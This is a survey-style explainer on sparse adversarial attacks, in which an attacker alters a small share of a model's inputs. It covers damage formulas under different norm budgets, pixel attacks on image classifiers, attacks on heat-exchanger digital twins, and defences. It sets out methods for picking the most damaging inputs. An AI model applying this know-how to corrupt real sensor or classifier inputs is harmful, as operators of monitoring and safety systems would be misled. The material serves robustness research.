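# Sparse sensor attacks: how much damage an adversary can do with a small share of a model's inputs

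## What it means to control some of a model's inputs

In a sparse sensor attack, a model draws its input from many sources, and the attacker alters or withholds the readings from only some of them. The model may classify photographs, forecast traffic or weather, or work out the state of a machine from its gauges. Most research on adversarial inputs (inputs changed on purpose to make a model err) assumes that the attacker controls every input. An attacker who controls only 3 of 100 gauges has less to work with, but could do 3% of the damage possible with all 100, or half of it, or nearly all.

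Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, consider a model with 500 inputs, of which an adversary is likely to reach 50, and ask how that compares with access to 100 or 5. In control engineering, Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, list the estimation of sparse attacks on sensor measurements as one of seven strands of research on sparsity, by which they mean that only a small subset of components is active and the rest are zero. How an attacker gains access to sensors is a separate question from how much damage that access allows. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), who attack a model of a heat exchanger in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, assume that the adversary can already corrupt readings before they reach the model.

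### Sensors, shares and kinds of attack

A sensor is a source of input that an attacker controls either entirely or not at all. It may supply one number or many, so the way sensors are counted affects every percentage that follows. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel with its three colour values as one unit. Godfrey and colleagues count each colour value separately, which gives 150,528 inputs for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. One per cent is the same quantity of numbers on either count, but an attacker who can choose individual colour values can alter up to three times as many pixels.

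The control fraction is the share of sensors whose readings the attacker can alter or withhold. *Feature Shift Detection* (2021) measures attack strength by the number of compromised sensors, so the weakest attacker controls one sensor and the strongest controls all of them. Dividing that number by the total number of sensors gives the control fraction. An attack with a control fraction of 100% is called a full-control attack and is the baseline for all others. The damage ratio is the damage of a sparse attack divided by the damage of the full-control attack under the same limits on change.

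When an adversary controls fewer than all of a model's sensors, the damage depends on which ones. In a top-n% attack, the adversary ranks the sensors by their influence on the model's output and alters only the top n%. In a drop-n% attack, the adversary withholds the readings from those same sensors, and the damage also depends on how the model fills in the missing readings. The random-n% baseline alters or withholds a random n% of sensors in the same way, so comparing it with the corresponding attack shows how much damage the targeting adds.

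None of these names is standard, and the same attacks appear in the literature under several others. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls a list of numbers k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, so a k-sparse attack changes at most k inputs. Work on image classifiers more often calls this an "L0 attack". Researchers on traffic forecasting call the chosen road sensors victim nodes. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) uses "non-random" for an attack on the sensors where tampering does the most damage. *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack* (2020) studies an attack closely related to the drop attack, in which the adversary removes sensors. Each sensor has its own cost, the adversary has a fixed budget, and a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements)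 runs on the remaining sensors. If every sensor costs the same, the budget is equivalent to a limit on the number of sensors removed.

There is also more than one way to rank devices by influence. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) compares four ways of picking the compromised devices, for attacks that range from a single device to a third of the deployment. One picks them at random. Two use a device's position in the network, measured by the number of adjoining links or by how often shortest routes pass through it. The fourth is a greedy method, which at each step adds the device that most increases the impact. Ranking by position requires only a map, while ranking by impact requires some knowledge of the model. The usual distinction is between a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters and can compute with them, and a black-box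 attacker, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

### Sensitivity, and the size of a change

The most common way to rank inputs by impact uses the gradient, which lists the output's sensitivity to each input. Sensitivity is the change in the output divided by a small change in one sensor's reading, with all other readings held fixed. If a rise of 0.1 in a temperature reading raises the output by 0.5, the sensitivity to that sensor is 5. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient in a single backward pass through the model, and a black-box attacker can estimate it by slightly changing each input in turn.

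Comparing sensitivities requires a common scale for the inputs and a single output to measure. A thermometer that reports in thousandths of a degree has a sensitivity a thousand times smaller than the same thermometer reporting in degrees, even though the attack is the same, so researchers tend to rescale the inputs. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, for instance, states the size of a slow false drift as a fraction of the sensor's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its readings. Researchers also have to choose an output, because a weather model produces thousands of numbers and a classifier produces a score for every class. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use the loss, which measures the model's error, and define adversarial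 damage as its average rise after the attack. Treating the outputs one at a time and adding up the results would overstate the damage because, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once.

The size of an attack needs a measure too, since it consists of many changes at the same time. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) sets out the three norms in common use. The L0 norm counts how many inputs have changed and ignores by how much. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. If an attacker raises one reading by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the L0 norm of the attack is 2, the L2 norm is 5 and the L-infinity norm is 4. (The L1 norm, the plain sum of absolute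 changes, is 7.)

### Three budget rules

A perturbation budget limits how far the attacker may move the readings. Three rules for setting this budget are in use, and comparing an attack on a few sensors with an attack on all of them means something different under each rule.

Under a per-sensor limit, which is a bound on the L-infinity norm, the attacker may change each sensor it controls by up to some amount ε. The limit applies to each sensor separately, so for a given ε, the number of sensors the attacker controls determines its total budget.

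Under a shared limit, ε caps the L2 norm of all the changes together. An attacker who controls a single sensor can change it by up to ε. An attacker who controls every sensor has the same total limit but can spread the change across them.

The last rule lets the attacker set a sensor to any value within its range. Croce and Hein's L0 attack can change a pixel to any colour, which they liken to dirt on a windshield or a sticker on an object. Roy and colleagues let the inlet temperature of their heat exchanger take any value from 275.4 to 309.4 kelvin. Full control of the inputs is an odd standard under this rule, because an attacker who can set every pixel to any colour can replace the photograph with a different one, and no classifier could be expected to recognise the original. The only real restraint is the number of sensors the attacker controls, so studies under this rule tend to report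 how few inputs an attack needs.

Combining rules can greatly increase the number of inputs an attacker must change. For one photograph, Croce and Hein needed to change 0.04% of the pixels when they could use any colour, but 2.7%, nearly seventy times as many, with an attack that also capped the change to each pixel. For the same reason, comparing a sparse attack under the range rule with a full-control attack under a small per-sensor limit makes little sense, although both are standard in the image literature. A few enormous changes can easily do more harm than many tiny ones, so the ratio of the harm done by the two attacks is a poor measure of the value of access.

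### The first-order damage of attacking a set of sensors

The model's output responds almost linearly to small changes in its inputs. An attack on a set S of sensors therefore shifts the output by roughly the sum of gᵢ × δᵢ over the sensors in S, where gᵢ is the output's sensitivity to sensor i and δᵢ is the change to that sensor's reading. The attacker wants to make this sum as large as the budget permits.

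With a per-sensor limit the solution is immediate. The terms do not compete with one another, so the attacker moves each sensor by the full ε, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term becomes ε × |gᵢ|, and

damage of S ≈ ε × (sum of |gᵢ| over S).

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument, with S equal to all inputs, to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. With n inputs of average sensitivity m, the output moves by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single reading moves by more than ε. The attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel, a contrast that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stress.

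With a shared L2 limit the terms do compete, because budget spent on one sensor is lost to the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer: the sum of gᵢ × δᵢ cannot exceed the L2 norm of the changes times the L2 norm of the sensitivities in S, and it reaches that bound when each change is proportional to the sensitivity of its sensor. So

damage of S ≈ ε × √(sum of gᵢ² over S).

Both formulas are special cases of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' lemma that the damage equals the limit times the "dual" norm of the gradient. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual. Under a shared L1 limit, the dual is L-infinity, so the damage is ε times the largest single sensitivity, and an attacker who controls the most sensitive input gains nothing from controlling others. Godfrey and colleagues note that the best attack puts the whole perturbation on that input.

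If a sensor supplies several numbers, its sensitivity is the sum of their absolute sensitivities when the limit applies to each number, and the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities when they share an L2 limit. Under the range rule, rᵢ, the distance that sensor i's reading can still move in the harmful direction, replaces ε, and the damage becomes the sum of |gᵢ| × rᵢ. The attacker then has to rank sensors by this product, since a very sensitive gauge is a poor target if its reading can barely move.

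### A hundred sensors

Suppose a model has 100 sensors on a common scale. One has sensitivity 10, nine have sensitivity 2, and the other ninety have sensitivity 0.2. The absolute sensitivities sum to 10 + 18 + 18 = 46. Their squares sum to 100 + 36 + 3.6 = 139.6, and the square root of that sum is about 11.8.

| Attack | Damage, limit ε on each sensor | Share of full control | Damage, one L2 limit ε for all | Share of full control |
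|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10ε | 21.7% | 10ε | 84.6% |
| Top 10% | 28ε | 60.9% | 11.7ε | 98.7% |
| Full control | 46ε | 100% | 11.8ε | 100% |

Under the per-sensor limit, the ninety dull sensors together contribute as much as the nine middling ones. Under the shared limit they contribute very little, because squaring shrinks small numbers relative to large ones. The top-1% attack does the same damage under both limits, but an attacker with full control does less under the shared limit. The damage ratio is therefore higher there, at 84.6%, even though the single sensor is no more dangerous.

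That last point depends on the choice to use the same ε for both rules. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest scaling the L2 limit with the square root of the number of inputs for a fair comparison, so that an evenly spread attack still moves each input by ε. With 100 sensors, the shared limit becomes 10ε. The shares in the table don't change, but the one-sensor attacker can now move that sensor's reading by 10ε and do damage of 100ε, more than twice what full control achieves under the per-sensor rule. Neither formula covers whether a reading could move ten times as far without leaving the sensor's range or being noticed.

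Under a per-sensor limit, a sparse attacker can match full control only if the limit is raised. In the example, the top-1% attacker needs 46/10 = 4.6 times the limit, and the top-10% attacker needs 1.64 times. Under the shared rule, the factors are 1.18 and 1.01.

How much damage an adversary can do with a few sensors depends on how unequal the sensitivities are, which Roy and colleagues express as an effective perturbation dimension, a number between 1 and the number of inputs. If all 100 sensors had the same sensitivity, the best 10% would do 10% of the full damage under a per-sensor limit, which is also the average for a random 10%. Under a shared L2 limit, they would do 31.6%. When sensitivities are unequal, the damage added by each further sensor falls quickly. In the example, the first sensor adds 10ε, each of the next nine adds 2ε, and each of the rest adds 0.2ε. *Cyber Security of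 Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* describes the same decline in its own setting, until compromising one more sensor does no more harm than ordinary noise would.

Many studies instead report a success rate, the share of cases in which the attack changes a decision or pushes the error past a threshold. For a linear classifier, Godfrey and colleagues prove that the smallest limit sufficient for success is the output's distance from the decision boundary divided by the dual norm of the sensitivities in S. Suppose the output in the example must shift by 20 to change the decision, and the per-sensor limit is 1. Full control shifts it by 46 and control of the top 10% shifts it by 28, so both succeed. Control of the top 1% shifts it by only 10 and fails. The top-10% attack therefore gets the same success score as full control, and the top-1% attack gets zero, although their damage ratios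 are 60.9% and 21.7%. A sparse attack may have a success rate near 100% only because the threshold was low.

### Where the first-order picture fails

The formulas use slopes measured at the unaltered reading, and they are exact only for vanishingly small changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order terms may dominate for larger changes, though the first-order term seemed to prevail in their experiments on image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make common networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train, which would explain this result. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports contrary evidence. The networks it examines pass through many separate linear regions between an image and its adversarial counterpart, significantly more than along a random direction, and the paper concludes that this refutes the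 linear explanation. Both results can probably be right, since the slope may change many times but so slightly that the first-order estimate stays close. But the approximation is least secure for sparse attacks. An attacker who makes up for controlling fewer sensors by moving one sensor 4.6 times as far relies on the slope to hold over 4.6 times the distance, and under the range rule the distance may be greater still.

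Saturation, the flattening of a response beyond some point, can raise or lower the damage ratio. If the output in the example could not shift by more than 28ε, the top-10% attack would do as much damage as full control. If instead the response to the most sensitive sensor flattened after half the permitted change, that sensor would contribute 5ε, and the top-1% attack would fall from 21.7% to about 12% of full control. Saturation can also make the sensitivity ranking misleading. A sensor whose response is flat at its present reading has a sensitivity near zero, so a gradient-based attacker would skip it even if a large change in its reading would change the output.

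The formulas also assume that the sensors contribute independently, which can be badly wrong. For example, if a model outputs the median of three gauges that read 9, 10 and 11, the output is 10. The middle gauge has sensitivity 1 and the others have sensitivity 0, so the formula attributes all the possible damage to the middle gauge. But an attacker who controls only that gauge can move the output by at most 1, because another gauge then becomes the median. An attacker who controls any two gauges can set the output to any value in the gauges' range.

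When sensors interact, the top-ranked sensors may not form the most damaging set. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 sensors from 100, and Ballotta and colleagues describe problems with a cap on the number of active components as combinatorial and usually intractable. Attackers and testers therefore use shortcuts, such as the greedy method from the pedestrian study. Croce and Hein test each pixel on its own, rank the results, and then draw random combinations weighted towards the top of the list, partly because a poor early choice can hurt a step-by-step search. These methods find damaging sets without proving that no worse set exists, so the measured damage of a top-n% attack is a lower bound on what an attacker with n% of the sensors could do.

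## Image classifiers: random pixels and chosen pixels

In 2023, Godfrey and colleagues measured how an attack on an image classifier weakens as the attacker controls fewer inputs. They picked the inputs at random, so their results are a baseline for an attacker who controls a random n% of them. An attacker who can choose the pixels does far better, and later research has shown that a few pixels are usually enough to fool an ordinary classifier.

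### Attacks on a random subset of inputs

Godfrey and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds a perturbation in small steps. At each step the attacker uses the gradient to move the controlled inputs in the direction that raises the loss, then scales the perturbation back if it exceeds the budget. They allowed 16 steps and drew a new random subset of inputs for every image. They attacked a small network for the handwritten digits of MNIST (784 inputs), a ResNet9 for the thumbnail photographs of CIFAR10 (3,072 inputs) and a ResNet50 for the larger photographs of ImageNet (150,528 inputs). They measured success by the model's error rate after the attack, which includes images the model gets wrong without an attack (about 27% for ImageNet).

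Success fell markedly only once the attacker controlled fewer than about 10% of the inputs. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against the budget ε, each subset size gave a separate curve, but the curves had the same shape and differed only in how far they stretched along the horizontal axis. Success therefore depended on a single quantity,

ε × (d/n)^(1/q),

where d is the number of controlled inputs, n is the number of all inputs, and q comes from the norm that limits the attack. If the limit is on the Lp norm, then 1/p + 1/q = 1. A per-sensor limit has p = ∞ and q = 1, so the attacker's budget shrinks in proportion to the share controlled. A shared L2 limit has p = q = 2, so the budget shrinks with the square root of the share. To match full control, an attacker with a random 1% of the inputs needs 100 times the limit under the per-sensor rule and 10 times the limit under the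 shared one.

Losing control of 90% of the inputs cuts the adversary's effective per-sensor budget tenfold but hardly lowers the success rate. This is probably because, at most of the budgets tested, full control pushes the output so far past the decision boundary that a tenth of the push is still enough to cross it. The share at which success starts to fall, here 10%, therefore depends on ε and would be larger if ε were smaller.

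### Why the share enters as a power

The rule follows from the condition for fooling a linear classifier: |output|, its distance from the decision boundary, must be at most ε times the dual norm of the sensitivities in the controlled set S. For general q, that norm is

(sum of |gᵢ|^q over S)^(1/q).

If S is a random d of the n inputs, each input has a chance d/n of being in it. The sum inside the brackets is then, on average, d/n times the sum over all inputs. Taking the q-th root gives a typical dual norm of (d/n)^(1/q) times the dual norm under full control. The condition for success becomes

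|output| ≤ ε × (d/n)^(1/q) × (dual norm of all sensitivities).

The output and the last factor depend only on the model and the image, so the attacker's access and budget affect the result only through ε × (d/n)^(1/q). Godfrey and colleagues see the close fit of their curves as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly near each input.

The derivation is exact for the average of the q-th powers of the damage. Under a per-sensor limit, q is 1, so the average damage of a random subset is exactly d/n of the damage under full control. Under a shared L2 limit, √(d/n) is the root mean square, and the ordinary average is somewhat lower. Under a shared L1 limit, damage depends only on the most sensitive input the attacker controls. A small random subset will usually miss the most sensitive input overall, so the share matters even though 1/q is zero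 and the rule implies it doesn't. The measured curves roughly coincided when the attacker controlled a large share of the inputs and diverged when the share was small.

The 100-sensor example, in which one sensor is five times as sensitive as any other, shows how much an average can hide. Under a per-sensor limit, ten sensors picked at random do 4.6ε of damage on average, which is 10% of the 46ε of full control. Under a shared L2 limit, the root mean square is 3.7ε, about 32% of full control. But nine draws in ten miss the strongest sensor:

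| Random 10 of 100 sensors | Per-sensor limit, average share of full control | Shared L2 limit, root-mean-square share |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that miss the strongest sensor (90%) | 8% | 17% |
| Draws that include it (10%) | 29% | 86% |
| All draws | 10% | 32% |

Few individual draws come out near 32%, and the plain average under the shared limit is only about 22%. This matters much less for images, because a tenth of an ImageNet photograph is about 15,000 values, and sums over that many inputs vary little from draw to draw unless a few inputs dominate. For a model with a few dozen gauges, the rule gives the average over many attackers and may be a poor estimate for any one of them.

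### Random directions and viable subspaces

The square root had appeared earlier, in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard. They proved that, for an attacker confined to m random directions in a d-dimensional space, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the decision is about √(d/m) times the smallest unrestricted one. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as large, but they note that it might still be imperceptible in a complex image.

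For a classifier that is not linear, the proof requires a nearly flat decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure the boundary's curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side while touching it, and the maximum curvature they can tolerate is proportional to m/d. The limit is stricter when m is smaller because an attacker with fewer directions has to travel further to reach the boundary, which must stay nearly flat over that longer distance.

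Moving along a random direction differs from changing a random sensor because it changes every input at once, in fixed proportions, so each direction changes the strongest sensor a little. In the 100-sensor example, about two in three random ten-dimensional subspaces would allow between 24% and 38% of the full damage under a shared L2 limit. Ten random sensors usually allow much less, and occasionally much more. Godfrey and colleagues tried both kinds of subspace on MNIST under an L2 limit and found similar results, as expected when no single pixel dominates.

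Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, focus on which subspace the attacker has. They call a subspace adversarially viable if it overlaps enough with the gradient. To measure the overlap, they scale the gradient to length 1 and take the length of its projection onto the subspace. A subspace is (α, δ)-viable if the overlap is at least α for all but a share δ of the inputs. If the overlap is zero, no perturbation within the subspace has any effect, to first order.

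When the subspace is a set of sensors, the overlap equals the damage ratio under a shared L2 limit, so the strongest sensor in the example has an overlap of 84.6% alone. A random subspace of k dimensions has an overlap of about √(k/d), the same square-root result as before. Dohmatob and colleagues show that an attacker can do better by collecting the gradients for many images and keeping the k directions along which they vary most. If a few directions account for most of the variation, a small subspace works on most images. Their lower bound on the share of images fooled is the share close enough to the decision boundary, minus the share with too little overlap and the share with weak gradients. The bound was close to the measured rates in their experiments, which included telling the digit 0 from 8.

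This account also distinguishes attackers who choose which inputs to alter for each image from attackers who control the same inputs every time, a comparison the image literature seldom makes. The second kind needs the gradient to point in much the same direction from one image to the next. An attacker who has compromised three particular gauges is of the second kind, while nearly all the pixel attacks described below are of the first.

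### Searching for the smallest set of pixels

Godfrey and colleagues caution that particular subspaces probably allow higher success than the random ones they used. The next step is to look for the smallest set of pixels that fools the model. As with sets of sensors, there are far too many combinations to try, and the attacker also has to pick the colours. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Gradients don't help directly, because the number of changed inputs jumps in whole steps and its slope is zero everywhere else.

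*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count of changed inputs with a smooth approximation, in which a change of size x contributes x²/(x² + σ), with σ = 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of an input, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack uses gradient descent to minimize the sum of this smooth count and a penalty that stays above zero until the model misclassifies the image.

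The smooth count alone tends to leave tiny changes on almost every input, so after each step σ-zero sets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the model misclassifies the image and lowers it when the model classifies the image correctly again. Cinà and colleagues tested versions of σ-zero with parts removed. The weakest version changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 values in a typical CIFAR10 image, while the full method changed 32 on the same model.

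Zhong and Liu, in *Sparse-PGD*, fix the number of pixels in advance and look for the most harmful way to change them. Their attack keeps a score and a proposed new colour for every pixel, and changes only the pixels with the highest scores. It updates scores and colours by gradient steps, and draws new scores at random if the selection hasn't changed for three steps. They run two versions of their attack together with Sparse-RS, an older black-box attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it makes the model perform worse. The combination, called sparse-AutoAttack, counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

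*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin et al., 2025) approximates the same NP-hard problem with a different parameterisation. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the label that the model assigns. The attacker starts with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, restores the original values in groups, and keeps each restoration only if the label stays wrong. A small learned controller chooses how to form the groups and how large to make them.

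### How few pixels are enough

Attacks on ordinary models need to change very few values. Zhou and colleagues report that σ-zero needed to change a median of 0.13% of the values in a CIFAR10 image, or 4 of 3,072. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the median was about 0.01%, or roughly 15 of 150,528. Their own attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, needed to change about 8 values on CIFAR10 after 500 queries and about 60 on ImageNet after 5,000. An attacker without access to the gradient therefore has to change more values, but still far fewer than 1% of them.

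Forcing the model to give a particular wrong answer requires changing more values. The σ-zero medians rose to about 11 values on CIFAR10 and 135 on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues used only 100 CIFAR10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each kind of attack, so the exact medians are uncertain, but sampling error wouldn't change their order of magnitude.

An attack must change more values to fool a robustly trained model. Developers of these models use adversarial training, which includes attacked images with the correct labels in each round of training. On four such models for CIFAR10, Cinà and colleagues found medians of 11, 15, 20 and 32 changed values, between 0.4% and 1% of the input. On ImageNet, the median was 5 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 3, 13 and 23 for three robust models. An image that the model already misclassifies counts as needing no changes, which lowers the median for models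 with low accuracy on unaltered images. The robust model with a median of 3 is therefore not necessarily weaker than the ordinary one.

These figures count single colour values, whereas Zhong and Liu count pixels and let the attacker change all three colour values in each. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR10 after sparse-AutoAttack changed 15 pixels (1.5% of the image) or 20 pixels (2%).

| How the model was trained | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, 15 pixels changed | Accuracy, 20 pixels changed |
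|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks (four models) | 84.6–92.4% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against L2 attacks (four models) | 89.8–95.2% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against L1 attacks (two models) | 76.2–80.7% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against sparse attacks, sTRADES method | 90.3% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

(The sTRADES figures come from two models, one trained for each pixel count. The one for 20 pixels had 89.8% accuracy on unaltered images.)

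The share is even smaller for larger images. An ordinary model for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, fell from 83% accuracy to zero when the attacks changed 200 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. A model for German traffic signs fell from 99.9% to 0.3% when they changed 600 pixels, or 1.2%.

The choice of pixels explains only part of the difference between these figures and the 10% mark of 2023. Godfrey and colleagues also capped the size of the changes, whereas these attackers can give a pixel any colour, and Croce and Hein's photograph shows how much difference that freedom makes. The rule for random subsets still describes the attacker it was derived for, but later work changed the estimate of the worst case. An attacker who can choose and overwrite the inputs needs well under 1% of them to fool an ordinary classifier.

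### Training against sparse attacks

Most of the robust models in the table were trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image, which protects them poorly against large changes to a few pixels. Among the robust models, those trained against L1 attacks do best, possibly because L1 attacks also tend to be fairly sparse.

Training against sparse attacks works much better, but only if the attack used in training is strong. Earlier researchers trained models with PGD₀, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then discards all but the largest changes. Two of these models were only 5.6% and 7.1% accurate with 15 pixels changed, worse than the models trained against L-infinity attacks. Zhong and Liu instead trained with their own attack, running it for 20 steps per batch of images and letting it change more pixels than it could in the test.

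The simpler version, called sAT, kept 37.6% accuracy on CIFAR10. sTRADES, which uses a training objective that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack, kept 63.7%. On ImageNet-100, sAT kept 61.2% with 200 pixels changed, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 86.2%, compared with 83% for the ordinary model. That is a large improvement, but a model that loses a quarter or more of its accuracy when 0.4% of the pixels are changed is still not very secure.

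*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two attacks that favour sparse changes and finds that both generally have to alter more inputs to succeed against adversarially trained models.

### Where the gradient picks the wrong pixels

All these accuracies are upper limits, since a better attack might make the model misclassify more images. Certified defences provide lower limits. On the sTRADES model, the two gradient-based versions of sparse-PGD left 83.8% and 85.9% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, which doesn't use the gradient, left only 63.7%. Testing that model with gradient attacks alone would have overstated its accuracy by about 20 points.

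*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) investigates why. The first-order estimate is unreliable for changes as large as a new colour, and the paper measures this by comparing the predicted and true effects of changing each further pixel. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models, where the estimate was practically useless. On two robust ImageNet models, the attack's changes to the 0.1% of pixels with the highest predicted damage slightly helped the classifier on average.

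The ranking fails mostly because each pixel's value changes so much. Interactions between pixels were a smaller problem. The effect of swapping one pixel for another was close to the sum of the effects of adding one and removing the other, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00.

A top-n% attack that ranks pixels by sensitivity and then overwrites them may therefore miss the most harmful ones. The gradient was much better at identifying which already changed pixels contributed little and could be given up than at identifying which pixels to add. On four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 for pixels to give up and 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add. The sign of the gradient also picked the best of a pixel's eight extreme colours in 26–36% of cases on the robust CIFAR10 models, compared with 12.5% by chance.

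*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search, an attack that uses the gradient, with some randomness, to choose which pixel swaps to try and keeps a swap only if it increases the model's true loss. The paper illustrates the benefit of checking the loss with an example in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20 and needs 10 helpful ones, and the gradient carries no information. A search that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300. In tests, the attack was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in 8 of 18 settings and at most one point weaker in 9 of the other 10.

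In the same comparison, with the number of pixels fixed, σ-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack on robust CIFAR10 models. Cinà and colleagues had found that σ-zero outperformed sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 configurations. The two results need not conflict, because Cinà and colleagues counted colour values, gave most attacks 1,000 steps and compared them one at a time, whereas sparse-AutoAttack counts pixels and combines three attacks of 10,000 steps each. Still, σ-zero's medians are best read as upper limits, since an attack may need fewer inputs.

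### Pixels that come in groups

Real sensors often supply many numbers at once, and some image attacks similarly change values in groups. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the smooth count from single values to pixels and to overlapping groups of pixels. Zhong and Liu adapted sparse-PGD to rows, columns and patches. When the attacker could overwrite one of the 32 rows in a CIFAR10 image, an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 1.0%.

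Under the row attack, the sTRADES model trained against scattered pixels kept 53.9% accuracy, and a model trained against row attacks kept 77.3%. A defender who knows how the inputs are grouped can therefore do much better than one who prepares for scattered changes, at least if the attacker is limited to those groups.

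## A heat-exchanger model: one to ten of 102 inputs

A model of an industrial system usually has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, and each input has a physical meaning. In March 2026, Roy and colleagues attacked four models of the same heat exchanger, altering at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 of 102 inputs. The models share their inputs and training data and are about equally accurate, so differences in damage come mainly from how each network is built.

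### The models and the attack

All four models are neural operators, networks that learn to imitate a physics solver. The solver takes 45 to 90 minutes to compute the flow through the exchanger, while a neural operator takes about two milliseconds. This speed makes them attractive for digital twins, which are ongoing simulations of a physical system that use data from its sensors. The inputs are the velocity and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the heat flux through the wall at 100 points along it. The outputs are the pressure and three components of velocity at each of 3,977 points, for a total of 15,908 numbers. Roy and colleagues trained the models on 1,236 simulations and attacked them on 310 others.

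MIMONet encodes the inlet readings, the flux profile and the location of interest separately, then passes all three codes to a final network. NOMAD adds the inlet and flux codes, multiplies the sum by the location code, and decodes the result. S-DeepONet processes the 100 flux values one after another. POD-DeepONet builds each output field from 32 fixed patterns extracted from the training simulations, so the network only predicts how much of each pattern to use.

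The black-box attacker uses differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. The search keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a list of inputs to alter and their new values. In each round, it creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to the best found so far. It keeps a new candidate only if it changes the output more than the one it would replace. The search runs for up to 150 rounds.

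The budget follows the range rule, with a range of one standard deviation either side of an input's training mean. For the inlet velocity, that is 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, so an attack can move a test case from 4.0 to 4.77, a change of nearly three standard deviations. Damage is the L2 norm of the change in the predicted fields divided by the L2 norm of the original prediction. An attack succeeds if the damage exceeds a threshold.

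### Chosen inputs and random inputs

The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack changed the output by more than 30%, with the rate for random alterations in brackets.

| Inputs altered | Share of 102 | MIMONet | NOMAD | S-DeepONet | POD-DeepONet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.4% (0.3%) | 8.6% (0.0%) | 17.1% (0.3%) | 24.5% (0.6%) |
| 3 | 2.9% | 13.1% (0.3%) | 22.6% (0.0%) | 94.5% (1.0%) | 25.2% (1.9%) |
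| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% (0.3%) | 47.7% (0.6%) | 100% (3.9%) | 28.4% (3.9%) |
| 10 | 9.8% | 36.1% (0.6%) | 62.3% (1.6%) | 100% (8.7%) | 29.6% (8.7%) |

S-DeepONet goes from fairly resistant to almost defenceless when the attacker gains two more inputs. NOMAD and MIMONet weaken gradually, and POD-DeepONet hardly changes.

The gap between chosen and random attacks is very large, but only part of it comes from choosing the right inputs. The random attacker also picks the new values at random, and gets only 50 tries per test case. The evolutionary search gets up to 6,000 model evaluations when changing one input and 60,000 when changing ten. A test that isolated the effect of input choice would pick the inputs at random and then search for the most harmful values, as Godfrey and colleagues did with image classifiers.

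The rates for chosen inputs are also lower bounds. At a 20% threshold, attacks on POD-DeepONet succeeded in 73.6% of cases with three inputs and 71.9% with ten. An attacker allowed ten inputs can do everything an attacker allowed three can, so the search must have missed some successful attacks.

### Which attacks caused errors of 37–63%

According to the study's abstract, altering fewer than 1% of inputs raised the error from about 1.5% to 37–63%. One input is 0.98% of 102, so only single-input attacks fit that description. These attacks changed the output by more than 10% in 87–100% of cases, depending on the model, by more than 20% in 52–71%, and by more than 30% in 9–25%, but never by more than 40%.

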